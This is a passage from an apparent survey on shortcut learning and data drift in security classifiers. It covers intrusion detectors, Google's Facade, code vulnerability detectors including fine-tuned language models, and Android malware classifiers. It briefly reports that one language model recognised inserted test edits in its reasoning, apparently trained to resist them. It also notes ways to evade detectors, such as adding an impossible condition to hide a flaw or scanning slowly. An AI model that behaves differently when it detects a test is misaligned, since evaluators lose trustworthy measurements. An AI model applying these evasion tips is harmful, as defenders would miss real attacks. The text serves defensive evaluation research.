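| 27 Android apps, recorded a month apart | 66.5 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| 25 Android apps, in different versions | 70.5 | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| 120 websites, from single packets | 61.4 | 9.5 | 20.5 |

Removing features recovered only part of the loss. The scores after removal are low, and they are probably closer to what these classifiers could achieve on another network.

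The gains were much smaller when the later traffic kept its original addresses and timestamps. The score rose from 22.7% to 40.1% on the VPN task, but only from 58.7% to 58.9% for the apps in different versions, and it did not change for the websites. An address helps identify a website as long as the site keeps it, so removing addresses brings no benefit on a network where they stay the same. Even on the imitated new network, a small neural network's score on the VPN task barely changed, from 21.2% to 21.1%.

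The large gains in the table are partly circular, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They changed the addresses and timestamps themselves, so a program that looks for features that stop working was bound to find them. They altered the check set in the same way as the verification set, so it can show whether the program overfitted to the particular flows in the verification set, but not whether the classifier would work on a third network.

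The method also found a shortcut that nobody had planned for, which is better evidence that it works. In the two app datasets, the recording devices had left their network hardware to calculate TCP checksums. Every packet in a flow was therefore stored with the same checksum, which acted as an identifier for that flow. The datasets' creators had also recorded the apps one after another, so ranges of these identifiers corresponded to particular apps. On the apps recorded a month apart, checksums were the third, fourth and fifth features that ShortcutCatcher removed. It could find them only because Zhao and colleagues had recalculated the checksums after changing the addresses, since the faulty checksums would still have looked like good features in the verification set.

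The main practical obstacle is obtaining labels from a second environment. A small number may be enough when the classes are common. For the apps in different versions, a verification set of 25 flows, one per app on average, gave an average score of 27.1%, compared with 28.5% for 250 flows and 16.6% without removal. But the results from 25 flows had a standard deviation of 6.6 points, so an auditor with one small sample could get a lower score than the average suggests.

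For the apps recorded a month apart, the score rose from 17.3% with one candidate per round to 30.9% with three, but then fell to 26.5% with five and 25.6% with seven. In principle, testing more candidates should help. Small samples may also explain the drop, since the verification set had only 270 flows for 27 apps and some of the choices between features were probably due to chance.

None of the four tasks involved attacks, and intrusion detection would need far more labelling. On the network from the first section, with 100 attacks in a million flows, an analyst labelling flows at random would have to check about 100,000 to find ten attacks. Staging attacks on the network that the detector will protect would be more practical. The operator should launch them from several machines at varied times, or the verification set could contain the same shortcuts as a testbed.

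### Unfamiliar users and files at Google

Some organisations have almost no examples of the attacks they want to detect. Google's Facade system looks for employees, or intruders using their accounts, who open documents and data unrelated to their work. In *Facade*, Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) describe training it without any examples of attacks. They represent each access as a pair of descriptions. One covers the document or other resource, mainly through the people who have opened it before, and the other covers the employee's role and colleagues. They create artificial anomalies by pairing the description of a resource one employee opened with the description of a different employee. The model learns to tell real pairs from mixed ones, and in use it gives high scores to accesses that resemble the mixed pairs.

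This method can easily produce a shortcut. If both halves include the employee's username, the usernames match in every real pair and differ in every mixed one, so a model can separate the two perfectly by comparing them. But every access in the company's logs is a real pair, including those made by a thief, so the model would score them all as normal and miss the thief. Kantchelian and colleagues warn that login cookies or matching timestamps can cause the same problem in ways that are harder to notice.

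Kantchelian and colleagues check for shortcuts by withholding a random 50% of users and resources from training. They then validate the model only on events from after the training period that involve at least one withheld user or resource. A model that has memorised particular people or files should do badly on these events. They found the check effective but say it detects only some shortcuts. A model that had learned to compare the timestamps in the two halves would probably pass, because the comparison works equally well for new employees and later dates.

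A simulated attack was a better test because it did not depend on the artificial pairs. Fifteen Google employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. A model that only compared usernames would have found them no more often than chance. With ten investigations a day, Facade identified three or four of the 15 in a company with more than 100,000 employees. A model trained on data that ended a year before the exercise ranked the most suspicious events about as well as newer models did, so it probably did not depend on details specific to one period.

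### Editing flaws in and out of code

An auditor can often remove a flaw from source code by changing a single number. *Are We Learning the Right Features?* (Das, Fabiha and colleagues, 2025) presents VIPer, a program that edits code automatically. Its feature-preserving edits change the code around a flaw but leave the flaw in place, and its feature-eliminating edits remove the flaw.

One example program reserves a block of 10 bytes and then copies ten integers into it. On most computers ten integers take up 40 bytes, so the program writes past the end of the block. VIPer finds the two lines involved by tracing how data moves through the program. It preserves the flaw by shrinking the block to 9 bytes or increasing the copy to 41 bytes, and eliminates it by enlarging the block to 40 bytes or reducing the copy to 10 bytes. A detector that recognizes the flaw should label the program "vulnerable"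 after either of the first two edits and "safe" after either of the last two.

Das and colleagues trained five detectors on SARD, a public collection of programs with comments that mark each flaw and its repair. They applied VIPer's edits for ten kinds of flaw. On average, about 2% of the feature-preserving edits changed a detector's prediction, but the detectors still predicted "vulnerable" after about 84% of the feature-eliminating edits.

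The 84% is the more damaging result. The 2% could mean either that the detectors are robust or that they ignore the block size and copy length, since in both cases the verdict would stay the same when those numbers change. The eliminating edits rule out the first explanation, because if a detector still labels the code "vulnerable" after the flaw has gone, the flaw was not necessary for its verdict. A developer who used such a detector would repair the code correctly and get the same warning again.

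The table shows the percentage of edits that each detector responded to correctly, for two of the ten flaws. In a double free, a program releases the same block of memory twice.

| Detector | Wrong block size: kept verdict when flaw remained | Wrong block size: changed verdict when flaw was gone | Double free: kept verdict when flaw remained | Double free: changed verdict when flaw was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
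| DeepWukong | 99 | 32 | 100 | 0 |
| ReVeal | 100 | 0 | 95 | 31 |
| DeepDFA | 98 | 0 | 94 | 17 |
| LineVul | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| SySeVR | 100 | 0 | 64 | 92 |

LineVul never changed its verdict after an edit to any of the ten flaws, which Das and colleagues attribute to severe overfitting to SARD. SySeVR changed its verdict for 92% of the repaired double frees, but also for 36% of the edits that left the double free in place. Part of its apparent success at recognising repairs may therefore have been a reaction to any change in that code.

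Das and colleagues also inserted code that does nothing. Adding a condition that can never be true, such as "if 0 equals 1, return", reduced recall by 29% for DeepWukong and 21% for ReVeal. They traced this to the training data, where the official repair in 326 SARD files adds such a condition. The detectors had probably learned to treat these conditions as a sign of safe code. DeepDFA analyses only how data moves through a program, which the inserted line doesn't affect, and its recall hardly changed. An attacker could therefore try to hide a flaw from DeepWukong or ReVeal by adding an impossible condition.

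The edits appear reliable, because Das and colleagues inspected a random sample of 363 files to confirm that each edit had kept or removed the flaw as intended. The 84% figure applies only to detectors trained on SARD, and detectors trained on larger projects could do better or worse. Das and colleagues repeated only the inserted-code tests on code from real projects, using one detector, and found similar effects.

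### Repaired functions from real projects

Real projects contain feature-eliminating edits, because developers remove a flaw when they patch a vulnerable function. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier tests on such pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, and reports that code language models, including large general-purpose ones, rarely judged both versions correctly.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, asked whether further training on vulnerability data solves this problem. Their test framework, TrapEval, combines functions from DiverseVul, PrimeVul and CVEfixes into two datasets. Both contain the same 24,747 vulnerable functions, but one adds 19,418 repaired versions of them and the other adds 19,418 unrelated safe functions. Any difference between a model's results on the two datasets therefore comes from the safe code.

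They trained five language models on each dataset. One version of each model learned to give only a verdict, while another learned to write out its reasoning first. A stronger model wrote the example reasoning for the second version, given the correct label and the developer's description of the repair.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent. The last column is recall minus the false-positive rate. It would be zero for a model that flagged everything and close to zero for one that guessed at random.

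| Trained on | Tested on | Reasoning | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | Recall minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated safe code | Unrelated safe code | No | 84.37 | 22.78 | 83.65 | 61.59 |
| Unrelated safe code | Repaired versions | No | 97.46 | 94.38 | 72.69 | 3.08 |
| Repaired versions | Repaired versions | No | 72.41 | 62.48 | 66.06 | 9.93 |
| Unrelated safe code | Unrelated safe code | Yes | 61.22 | 26.73 | 67.43 | 34.49 |
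| Unrelated safe code | Repaired versions | Yes | 63.42 | 59.70 | 60.92 | 3.72 |
| Repaired versions | Repaired versions | Yes | 49.30 | 42.95 | 54.33 | 6.35 |

The verdict-only model trained on unrelated safe code had an F1 of 83.65% when tested on the same kind of data. When the safe functions were repaired versions of vulnerable ones, it flagged 94.38% of them as vulnerable. Its F1 was still 72.69%, which a reader could easily mistake for moderate success.

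A program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored about the same. Its recall would be 1, and its precision would be p, the share of functions that are vulnerable, so its F1 would be

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

In the full dataset, p is 24,747 / 44,165, or 0.560, which gives an F1 of 71.8%. The model's reported accuracy, recall and false-positive rate imply a slightly higher p of 0.572 in the test set, which gives an F1 of just under 73%. The other four models scored between 72.4% and 72.9% in this test. The models trained on repaired versions were better at telling the two classes apart, but their F1 scores were lower because they flagged fewer functions. Huang and colleagues treat these lower scores as a worse result.

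The models trained on unrelated code had probably learned what kind of function tends to need security repairs. That could help a reviewer decide where to look first, but it cannot show whether a flaw is still there, because the repaired function usually has the same purpose and nearly the same length as the original.

Wrong labels cannot explain a result this poor. If a third of the "vulnerable" functions never contained a flaw, a perfect detector would flag the other two-thirds and none of the repaired versions, so its recall would still exceed its false-positive rate by about 67 points. Missing context matters more, since many flaws depend on code outside the function, but a repair often adds a check that is visible inside it. Training on the pairs widened the gap between recall and false-positive rate only slightly, from 2–3 points to 5–11 points across the five models.

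Training with explicit reasoning reduced false alarms but also lowered recall. For Qwen3-8B trained on unrelated code, the share of repaired functions it flagged fell from 94% to 60%, while recall fell from 97% to 63%. Most of this change, which Huang and colleagues consider a significant improvement, came from flagging fewer functions of both kinds. The gap between recall and false-positive rate rose only from 3.1 to 3.7 points. It had been 3.4 points when Qwen3-8B used its built-in reasoning before any further training.

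Huang and colleagues also applied seven semantics-preserving transformations, which edit code without changing its behaviour. They renamed parameters and functions, and added comments, spaces, line breaks, unused functions and code that could never run. F1 fell by 3.9 to 7.2 points for the verdict-only models, but mostly by about 1.1 points or less for the models trained to reason. This suggests the reasoning models depended less on the edited features, although their F1 scores also started lower and had less room to fall.

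In a third analysis, Huang and colleagues again trained the models on vulnerability–patch pairs and grouped the test pairs by how similar the two versions were. The recall of the verdict-only Qwen3-8B exceeded its false-positive rate by 8 points on the most similar pairs and by 28 points on the least similar. The model may have relied on the amount of changed text, but Huang and colleagues point out that small repairs are also harder for a human expert to recognise. The correlation was below 0.1 for every model, so the result is weak evidence of a shortcut.

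All five models have about seven or eight billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading models of 2026. Huang and colleagues argue that larger models are unlikely to avoid the problem without new training methods, but they did not test any larger models. The results also don't apply to agents that confirm a flaw by running the code, because a repaired function would no longer crash.

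### False conclusions from edited data

These tests depend on the edit changing only what the auditor intended. Suppose an auditor suspects that a port-scan detector relies on the timing pattern of one attack tool, so they space the scan's packets further apart. If the detector then misses the scan, it may have relied on that pattern, or on how many ports a machine tries in a short time, which is a core feature of fast scans. The auditor could separate these explanations by varying the gaps between packets while keeping the number of ports tried per minute the same.

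Names in code can cause the same confusion. Renaming a local variable doesn't remove the evidence of an overflow. But replacing the name of the copying function strcpy removes the information that the function is dangerous, so a wrong verdict after that change would not be a sign of a shortcut.

Some published edits may not work as described. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) collected 94 transformations from 28 publications and selected four of the publications for its experiments. Those four made 39 transformations available, but the researchers could use only 16 successfully. The paper recommends that future collections include a proof that each transformation is correct. Without a proof, an auditor can compile the edited program and run an input that triggers the flaw on both the original and edited versions.

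Even a correct edit can give misleading results if it makes the code unusual. When Lu and colleagues applied semantics-preserving edits, the language models' score for reasoning about vulnerabilities fell by 26.7% with a basic prompt and by 14.5% with a prompt based on a standard catalogue of weaknesses. Because the edits may also have made the code harder to follow, Lu and colleagues go too far when they conclude from the unchanged flaw that any such drop directly shows reliance on irrelevant features of the code. A second edit of similar size can serve as a control, much as Rahman and colleagues used dead code without misleading library calls.

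An audit that changes one feature at a time can miss correlated shortcuts. Suppose a detector trained on CyberFlowIoT-GICAP flags any flow that has the main attacker's address or falls within one of the attacks' time windows. If an auditor changes only the address or only the time of an attack flow, the detector still flags it because of the other feature. The auditor could wrongly conclude that neither feature matters, when an attacker using a different address outside those time windows would evade the detector.

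The reverse test would expose both shortcuts, because harmless flows with either the attacker's address or an attack's timestamp would trigger alerts. It would not expose the shortcut in a detector that required both, since adding only one to a harmless flow would have no effect. Changing either feature of an attack flow would reveal that shortcut. An auditor should therefore run both tests and also change suspected features in groups. With 20 suspected fields there are 190 pairs, which is manageable when the classifier doesn't need retraining, but the number of larger groups grows quickly.

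As with the packed malware, retraining can shift a classifier from one shortcut to another. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models, cites an experiment in which reducing reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on others. The auditor therefore has to repeat the tests on the retrained classifier.

A language model may also detect that it is being tested. Lu and colleagues found that one model explicitly identified the inserted edits in its written reasoning, and they suspect that its developers had trained it to resist them. Such a model could ignore an obviously artificial block of dead code and still be misled by the names and formatting programmers normally use. Edits that resemble ordinary changes in the same project would be a fairer test and harder to detect.

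## How attackers and software change the data

An auditor can edit one feature and hold the rest fixed, but once a classifier is in use, many features change at once, for three reasons. Harmless software and networks evolve, attackers adopt new aims and tools, and some attackers change their behaviour because the classifier is catching them. Only the third is adversarial shift. It is the hardest to plan for because it depends on the classifier, so installing a different classifier gives attackers a reason to change something else.

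### Change with and without an opponent

Harmless changes alone can badly degrade a classifier. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026) tested classifiers that predict which website someone is visiting through Tor, a network that hides its users' destinations. The most robust classifier's F1 fell from 0.972 to 0.907 after two months and 0.754 after six, because the web pages had changed. The same classifier handled a move to another network less well, so a verification set from a second network cannot replace one from a later date.

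The normal operation that an anomaly detector learns can also change. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), a detector trained on a testbed's data from 2015 did much worse on data from later years. Recalibrating its alarms helped little, which suggests, according to the paper, that configuration changes had altered the testbed's normal operation.

Both malicious and harmless domain names change over time. Malware on an infected machine often finds its controller by generating long lists of domain names, so that defenders cannot cut it off by blocking one. For *DRIFT*, Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026) collected such names and popular harmless ones from 2017 to 2025. About a third of the entries in a list of popular domains change within a year. One detector flagged hexieshaanxi, a legitimate Chinese domain, because its letter patterns differed from those in the mostly English-looking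 names used to train the detector.

The malware in the collection grew from 58 families in 2017 to 148 in 2024. New families aren't necessarily a response to detectors, since they may come from new criminals. The count probably also reflects when the archive added them, because 67 of the 148 appeared in a single year. Malware that is new to a classifier can defeat it even if no time has passed. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification*, Tran, Said and colleagues (2025) found that the performance of classifiers with over 94% accuracy dropped by up to 45% on variants missing from the training data.

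Some families now generate pronounceable or hyphenated names, such as elanat-amys. Lee and colleagues think attackers designed these names to pass as real ones. That is plausible, but neither names nor network traffic can prove a motive. If port scans become slower, for example, the attackers may be avoiding a detector, or they may have switched to a tool with a slower default setting.

### When hiding pays

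Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model adversarial shift as a game with two moves. The owner of a classifier publishes a rule f that gives +1 to those it accepts and −1 to those it rejects. A person with features x then chooses new features y to maximise

f(y) − c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so a rejected person will change if some acceptable y costs less than 2. Their example is a school that admits children from homes with many books because such children tend to do well. Parents can buy an attic full of books and never read them.

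The school can allow for this by raising its threshold. Suppose it wants families that own more than 100 books, and each extra book costs 0.02 on the same scale. A family will buy up to 99 books to get in. If the school demands 200, only families that already own more than 100 will find it worthwhile to reach the threshold. Hardt and colleagues show that an owner can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule for a class of simple cost functions that includes this one. For arbitrary cost functions, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable in general.

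Unlike the families in the example, who all know the rule and adjust to it, harmless users of a network usually don't know that a classifier exists. If an operator expects attackers to scan more slowly and lowers a scan detector's threshold to catch them, harmless machines that contact many ports will set off false alarms.

An attacker's choice can be written in the same way. Let V be the value of an attack that nobody detects, q₀ the probability that the classifier misses it now, and q₁ the probability after a change. Let C be the cost of the change, including anything the attack loses in speed or effect. The change pays if

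V(q₁ − q₀) − C > 0

The two-feature classifier from the first section relied on S, the time-to-live value, and caught 95% of attacks. An attacker who sets a harmless-looking value raises the chance of being missed from 5% to 100%. Changing this one setting gains the attacker 0.95V.

A classifier built on Z, the sign of port scanning, catches 85% of attacks, so an attacker gains 0.85V by evading it, where V is the value of an undetected attack. Suppose a scan takes ten minutes at full speed but a week at a speed slow enough to avoid detection. If the delay halves the value of the attack, the attacker's loss from hiding, C, is 0.5V, and scanning slowly is still worthwhile. If the target will have patched its software by then, C is V, and the attacker does better scanning at full speed. Core features therefore protect a network only when the attacker loses more by hiding them than it gains.

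The same change can be worthwhile for one attacker and not for another. A spy who wants one company's designs can scan slowly, but a criminal searching millions of machines for any weak one probably can't. Someone who writes an attack tool once and uses it in a thousand attacks can also spread the work of disguising it across all of them.

The attacker also has to know what to change. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a weak defence because a classifier's details can leak and outsiders can often infer its rule from its decisions. Such inference is a serious problem for malware classifiers, since an attacker can buy the product and test files against it. An intruder on someone else's network gets much less feedback, often learning only whether the connection still works.

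### Cheap core features and expensive shortcuts

Attackers can usually change a shortcut feature, such as a source address, easily because the attack works without it. Zhang (2024), in *Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models*, studied alerts from the security team of a supercomputing centre and found that about 75% of attackers' addresses were active on only one day. A classifier that had memorised one day's addresses would therefore have recognised few of the next day's. The centre was automatically blocking these addresses, so the figure doesn't measure how many attackers moved to new ones.

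Reputation is a shortcut that attackers can't easily change. A domain's age, for example, isn't part of what makes its traffic malicious, but an attacker can't make a new domain five years old. They have to wait, buy an old domain or break into one, all of which take time or money. A detector that relies on domain age may therefore work for years, though it will raise false alarms about new businesses.

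Attackers can also evade a classifier more easily when it checks for something that resembles a property instead of the property itself. A valid certificate from an established software company is hard to obtain, but the malware classifiers that Mohammed and Zhang examined relied on byte patterns from certificates, which can be much easier to reproduce.

Core features vary just as much. Hardt and colleagues point out that a spammer who removes the link to malware from a message has defeated the purpose of sending it. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about networks in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, where attackers can alter their traffic only in ways that still let the attack succeed. But in many attacks, the attacker can change some core features and still succeed. A high transfer rate is a core feature of fast file theft,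 for example, though a thief can usually copy the files more slowly. The total amount copied is harder to change, because the thief wants the files.

An auditor should therefore record whether each feature is part of the attack and how hard it would be to change. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) explains how these interact. The paper calls a response gaming if it changes the prediction but not the true label, and improvement if the true label gets better too. When a company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source software, applicants' extra contributions are improvement if the work makes them better engineers, and gaming if it only makes them look better.

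It seems to follow that a classifier built on non-causal features can only encourage gaming, but Miller and colleagues give a counterexample. Let X be a cause of quality Y, and let Z be an effect of Y. The classifier's score is Z alone. Suppose that changing X by a and Z by b costs

½(a² − ab + 1.25b²)

Because the middle term is negative, raising both together takes less effort than raising them separately. Someone who maximises b minus this effort will choose b = 1 and a = 0.5, so their true quality rises by 0.5 even though the classifier never uses X. If the middle term were positive, they would choose a = −0.5 and their quality would fall.

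A security classifier that relies on an account's history can delay attacks. If the easiest way to obtain a trusted account is to behave well for a year, a would-be attacker has a reason to do no harm during that year, but may still attack afterwards.

Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a classifier that reliably encourages improvement is as hard as working out which features cause the label. Security engineers have an advantage here, because they can remove a suspected feature from an attack and see whether the attack still works.

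### Retraining against attackers who respond

The game ends after two moves, but operators retrain their classifiers and attackers respond again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study what happens when a model influences the data it will later face. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, and judge the model by its average loss on that distribution:

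PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

An operator who retrains regularly instead chooses each new model to minimise the loss on D(θₜ), the data that the current model produced. If this process settles, it reaches a stable point, where retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it settles quickly if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to small changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

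Attackers can easily break the last condition. Suppose S predicts attacks in January, so the classifier follows it. Attackers then disguise their time-to-live values, S stops predicting attacks in February's data, and the retrained classifier follows Z. Disguising S no longer helps the attackers, so they go back to their tools' default settings. S predicts attacks again in March, and retraining brings back January's classifier. A small change in the weight on S is enough to change every attacker's decision at once.

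A stable model can still be far from the best available, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) note in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. In security, this danger is greatest when labels come only from alerts. Suppose attackers learn to avoid a detector completely. Nobody investigates their traffic, so it enters the next training set labeled as harmless. The detector already fits all of these labels, so retraining doesn't correct it, and it continues to miss every attacker.

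*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the stability guarantees to learning algorithms and loss functions that the 2020 result did not cover, including common ones. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model twice produces the same data both times, which is a more basic problem for security. Attackers learn and share tools, so a classifier that an operator withdraws and brings back a year later may face better-prepared attackers.

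### Testing in date order

Malware researchers have the longest records of how classifiers age. Their standard method comes from Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, who tested Android malware classifiers on 129,000 apps from three years. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, extended the work to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They set three conditions for a fair test:

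1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test data must match its share in the real world, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The second condition prevents a shortcut. If the malware is older than the harmless apps, a classifier can separate them by which Android functions existed when each was written.

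Kan and colleagues deliberately violated the conditions to measure how this affected two classifiers, Drebin and DeepDrebin. Drebin is a linear classifier that uses an app's permissions, function calls and similar properties, and DeepDrebin is a neural network with the same inputs. The table shows F1 scores when malware makes up 10% of both the training and test data.

| Test design | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
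|---|---|---|
| Random split across all years | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Tested on both older and newer apps | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different dates | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2018 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The random split nearly doubled Drebin's score compared with the realistic test. A faulty test doesn't always raise a classifier's score, though. In the third row, Drebin did worse than in the realistic test. The share of malware also affected scores, and DeepDrebin scored 0.84 even in date order when malware made up 90% of both its training and test data.

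A single average over four years hides how quickly a classifier fails, so the researchers divide the test data into periods, usually months, and calculate the area under time, or AUT. For a score f such as F1 measured in N periods,

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

AUT is the area under the line that joins the monthly scores, scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7, and so do three scores of 0.7. In month four, an operator would much prefer the classifier whose scores were not falling, so the curve should accompany the AUT.

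Ordering samples by date also requires trustworthy dates. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) warns that attackers can easily edit the creation date inside an Android app, and that old malware often reappears years later. It recommends using the date on which an app entered the market. Network and code data often lack usable dates altogether. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), most security benchmarks have no usable time axis, and no way of splitting a single snapshot can reveal drift.

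### Twelve years of Android malware

In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 858,859 apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 because too few apps were available. They describe each app in three ways: its files, its behaviour when run, and which of its functions call which others. They trained classifiers on apps from 2013 and never updated the classifiers. The table gives LightGBM's F1 in percent.

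| Features | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| Behaviour when run | 85.2 | 34.7 | 25.3 |
| Function calls | 91.5 | 32.6 | 29.8 |
| Best combination | 92.6 | 39.7 | 47.9 |

Most of the loss came within about three years, and after that the decline was not steady. The best combination scored eight points higher in 2018–2025 than in 2016–2017. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because Kamol and colleagues chose the best combination separately for each period. The scores also varied from year to year, with standard deviations of 24 to 32 points for the file features. But *LAMDA* (2025), an earlier Android benchmark that shares several authors with McNdroid, also reports F1 rising again after 2018. An operator therefore can't predict from last year's rate of decline when a classifier will become useless.

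F1 may also exaggerate how much the classifiers got worse. The paper reports the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious app higher than a random harmless one. For LightGBM with file features, this fell from 98.4% in 2014 to 82.3% in 2016–2017, then rose slightly to 84.0%. The classifier ranked apps much less accurately than at the start but still far better than chance, so some of the fall in F1 probably came from an alert threshold that no longer suited the data, or from a change in the share of malware. Adjusting the threshold takes much less work than building a new classifier.

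Kamol and colleagues compared how features were distributed and found that harmless apps had moved further from their 2013 patterns than malware had, especially in how their functions call each other. Alam and colleagues measured how confident classifiers were and found that drift mainly affects malware. These findings may be compatible, because a classifier can ignore large changes in one class but be affected by a small change in another if it relies on the feature that changed.

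### Lucky splits

The result of a test in date order still depends on which dates the researcher picks. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck. Using one dataset, they trained classifiers on each year's data from 2014 to 2017 and calculated the AUT for the following year.

| Classifier | 2014, then 2015 | 2015, then 2016 | 2016, then 2017 | 2017, then 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
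| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

MalScan was the worst of the four in the first two pairs of years, but a researcher who tested only the last pair would have ranked it first. Chow and colleagues propose reporting the mean and standard deviation over all the splits. This is better than using a single split, although four splits give only a rough idea of the spread.

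Months with few apps add more random variation to AUT, because it counts every month equally. December 2016 had only 75 apps in this dataset, and leaving it out raised the AUT of a fifth classifier from 0.46 to 0.49.

### Evidence from networks and code

Intrusion detectors have much shorter records. Michel and colleagues used UGR16, a dataset whose background traffic comes from a real provider's network in July and August 2016. They measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. A classifier with six basic flow features averaged 0.93 when its training and test data came from the same few days. When they trained it on the first two days and never retrained it, its score fell to 0.03 within weeks. When they instead retrained it on each preceding half-week of data, its lowest score was still only 0.05.

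Two of the six features were the port numbers, so the classifier may have relied on a shortcut, but the experiment doesn't test their effect separately. Michel and colleagues rated the source port as one of the most stable features. Their rating measures whether a feature's overall distribution changes, and a port can stay just as common after it stops being a sign of attacks.

Zhang's data are closer to daily practice. A classifier trained on one day of the supercomputing centre's traffic had an F1 that repeatedly dipped and recovered over the next 190 days, rather than declining steadily. The dips often came on days when the traffic looked least like the first day's, and a monthly check could easily have missed them. Malicious traffic changed more than harmless traffic, the reverse of the Android result. However, about 97% of the attack attempts that the centre blocked were scans, so the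 data provide little evidence about rarer intrusions.

Detectors of malware-generated domain names seem to lose accuracy much more slowly. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on names from 2017 to 2019, and its F1 over 2020 to 2025 was 0.96. Most of the older detectors they compared it with scored about 0.95. These scores are inflated because about two-thirds of the test names were malicious, judging by the reported precision and recall. Flagging every name would have given an F1 of about 0.81.

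The detector's false-positive rate on harmless names rose from 3.3% in 2020 to 9.7% in 2025. Some of that rise may come from the data collection, since the number of harmless names gathered per year fell from 15.6 million in 2022 to 1.9 million in 2024.

The closest thing to a date-ordered test for code classifiers is PrimeVul, which Ding and colleagues split by date. They also corrected its labels and removed duplicates, so it is unclear how much the passage of time contributed to the low scores. Malware results therefore have to serve as a substitute. Malware authors want to avoid detection, but most developers who write a flaw do so by accident and have no reason to hide it, so these results probably overstate adversarial shift in code, except where someone plants a flaw deliberately. They are a better guide to harmless change, because apps and source code both follow changes in libraries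 and programming habits.

### AI-written code and AI-assisted attacks

AI could speed up all three sources of change, but the best measurements are of what AI can do rather than of the data classifiers now receive. The vulnerability searches by Carlini and colleagues show that finding exploitable flaws has become much easier. They don't show how often attackers use such models or whether the resulting attacks look different in a flow record. McNdroid's harmless apps kept moving away from their 2013 patterns up to 2025, when many developers were using AI. Kamol and colleagues suggest that new programming interfaces, frameworks and development practices caused this change. Yearly averages can't separate AI-written code from the rest.

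The cost model gives some reason to expect that AI will lead attackers to change some features more than others. AI reduces the part of C that comes from skilled work, such as rewriting an attack tool. It does much less to reduce the parts that come from waiting, such as building up an account's reputation, or from physical limits, such as the amount of data a thief needs to move. If this is right, the features most at risk are core features that attackers left alone only because changing them took expertise. An auditor could record whether an attacker would need labour, time or access to change each feature, and check those that need labour more often than the rest.

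In source code, shortcuts based on names and formatting are the most exposed to change. An AI model that writes code for thousands of projects may make their style more uniform, and a detector that had learned to treat one project's style as a sign of flaws could then misjudge all of them in the same direction. If developers also use AI to repair many flaws, a detector's precision will fall because the flaws it looks for will be rarer.

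Researchers could test these expectations with matched samples of functions, some written by people and some by AI, for the same purpose and in the same project and month. They could confirm the flaws by running the code, then compare a detector's recall and false-positive rate on the two groups. Comparing code from 2022 with code from 2026 would not be enough, because libraries and projects also changed over those years.

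### Telling decay from shortcut learning

A falling score over time doesn't prove that a classifier relied on a shortcut, because core features and attack rates change too. A feature can be a real part of how one malware family works and still be useless against the next. Kan and colleagues treat features specific to one family as spurious correlations because they become useless when new families appear, but a classifier that relies on such a feature can still have learned something true about that family.

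Old malware keeps circulating, so testing a detector on later samples of the same families would help to separate these cases. If it still catches the old families but misses new ones, it has failed to generalise. If it misses old families whose behaviour hasn't changed, it probably relied on something accidental, such as how their authors packaged them.

An auditor who suspects a particular feature S can train one classifier with it and one without it, then test both on old and new data. If only the classifier trained with S does worse on the new data, as in the first section's example, using S caused the decline. If both decline equally, S doesn't explain the loss. The auditor can also restore S to its old value in attacks that the classifier now misses. If the classifier catches them again, the change in S caused the misses.

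Chow and colleagues extended the app-market experiment of Arp and colleagues, which doesn't involve time. They trained classifiers on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious apps from other markets. The best classifier had an F1 of 0.94 on new apps from the same mixture. Its F1 fell to 0.08 when the malicious test apps came from Google Play and the harmless ones from elsewhere.

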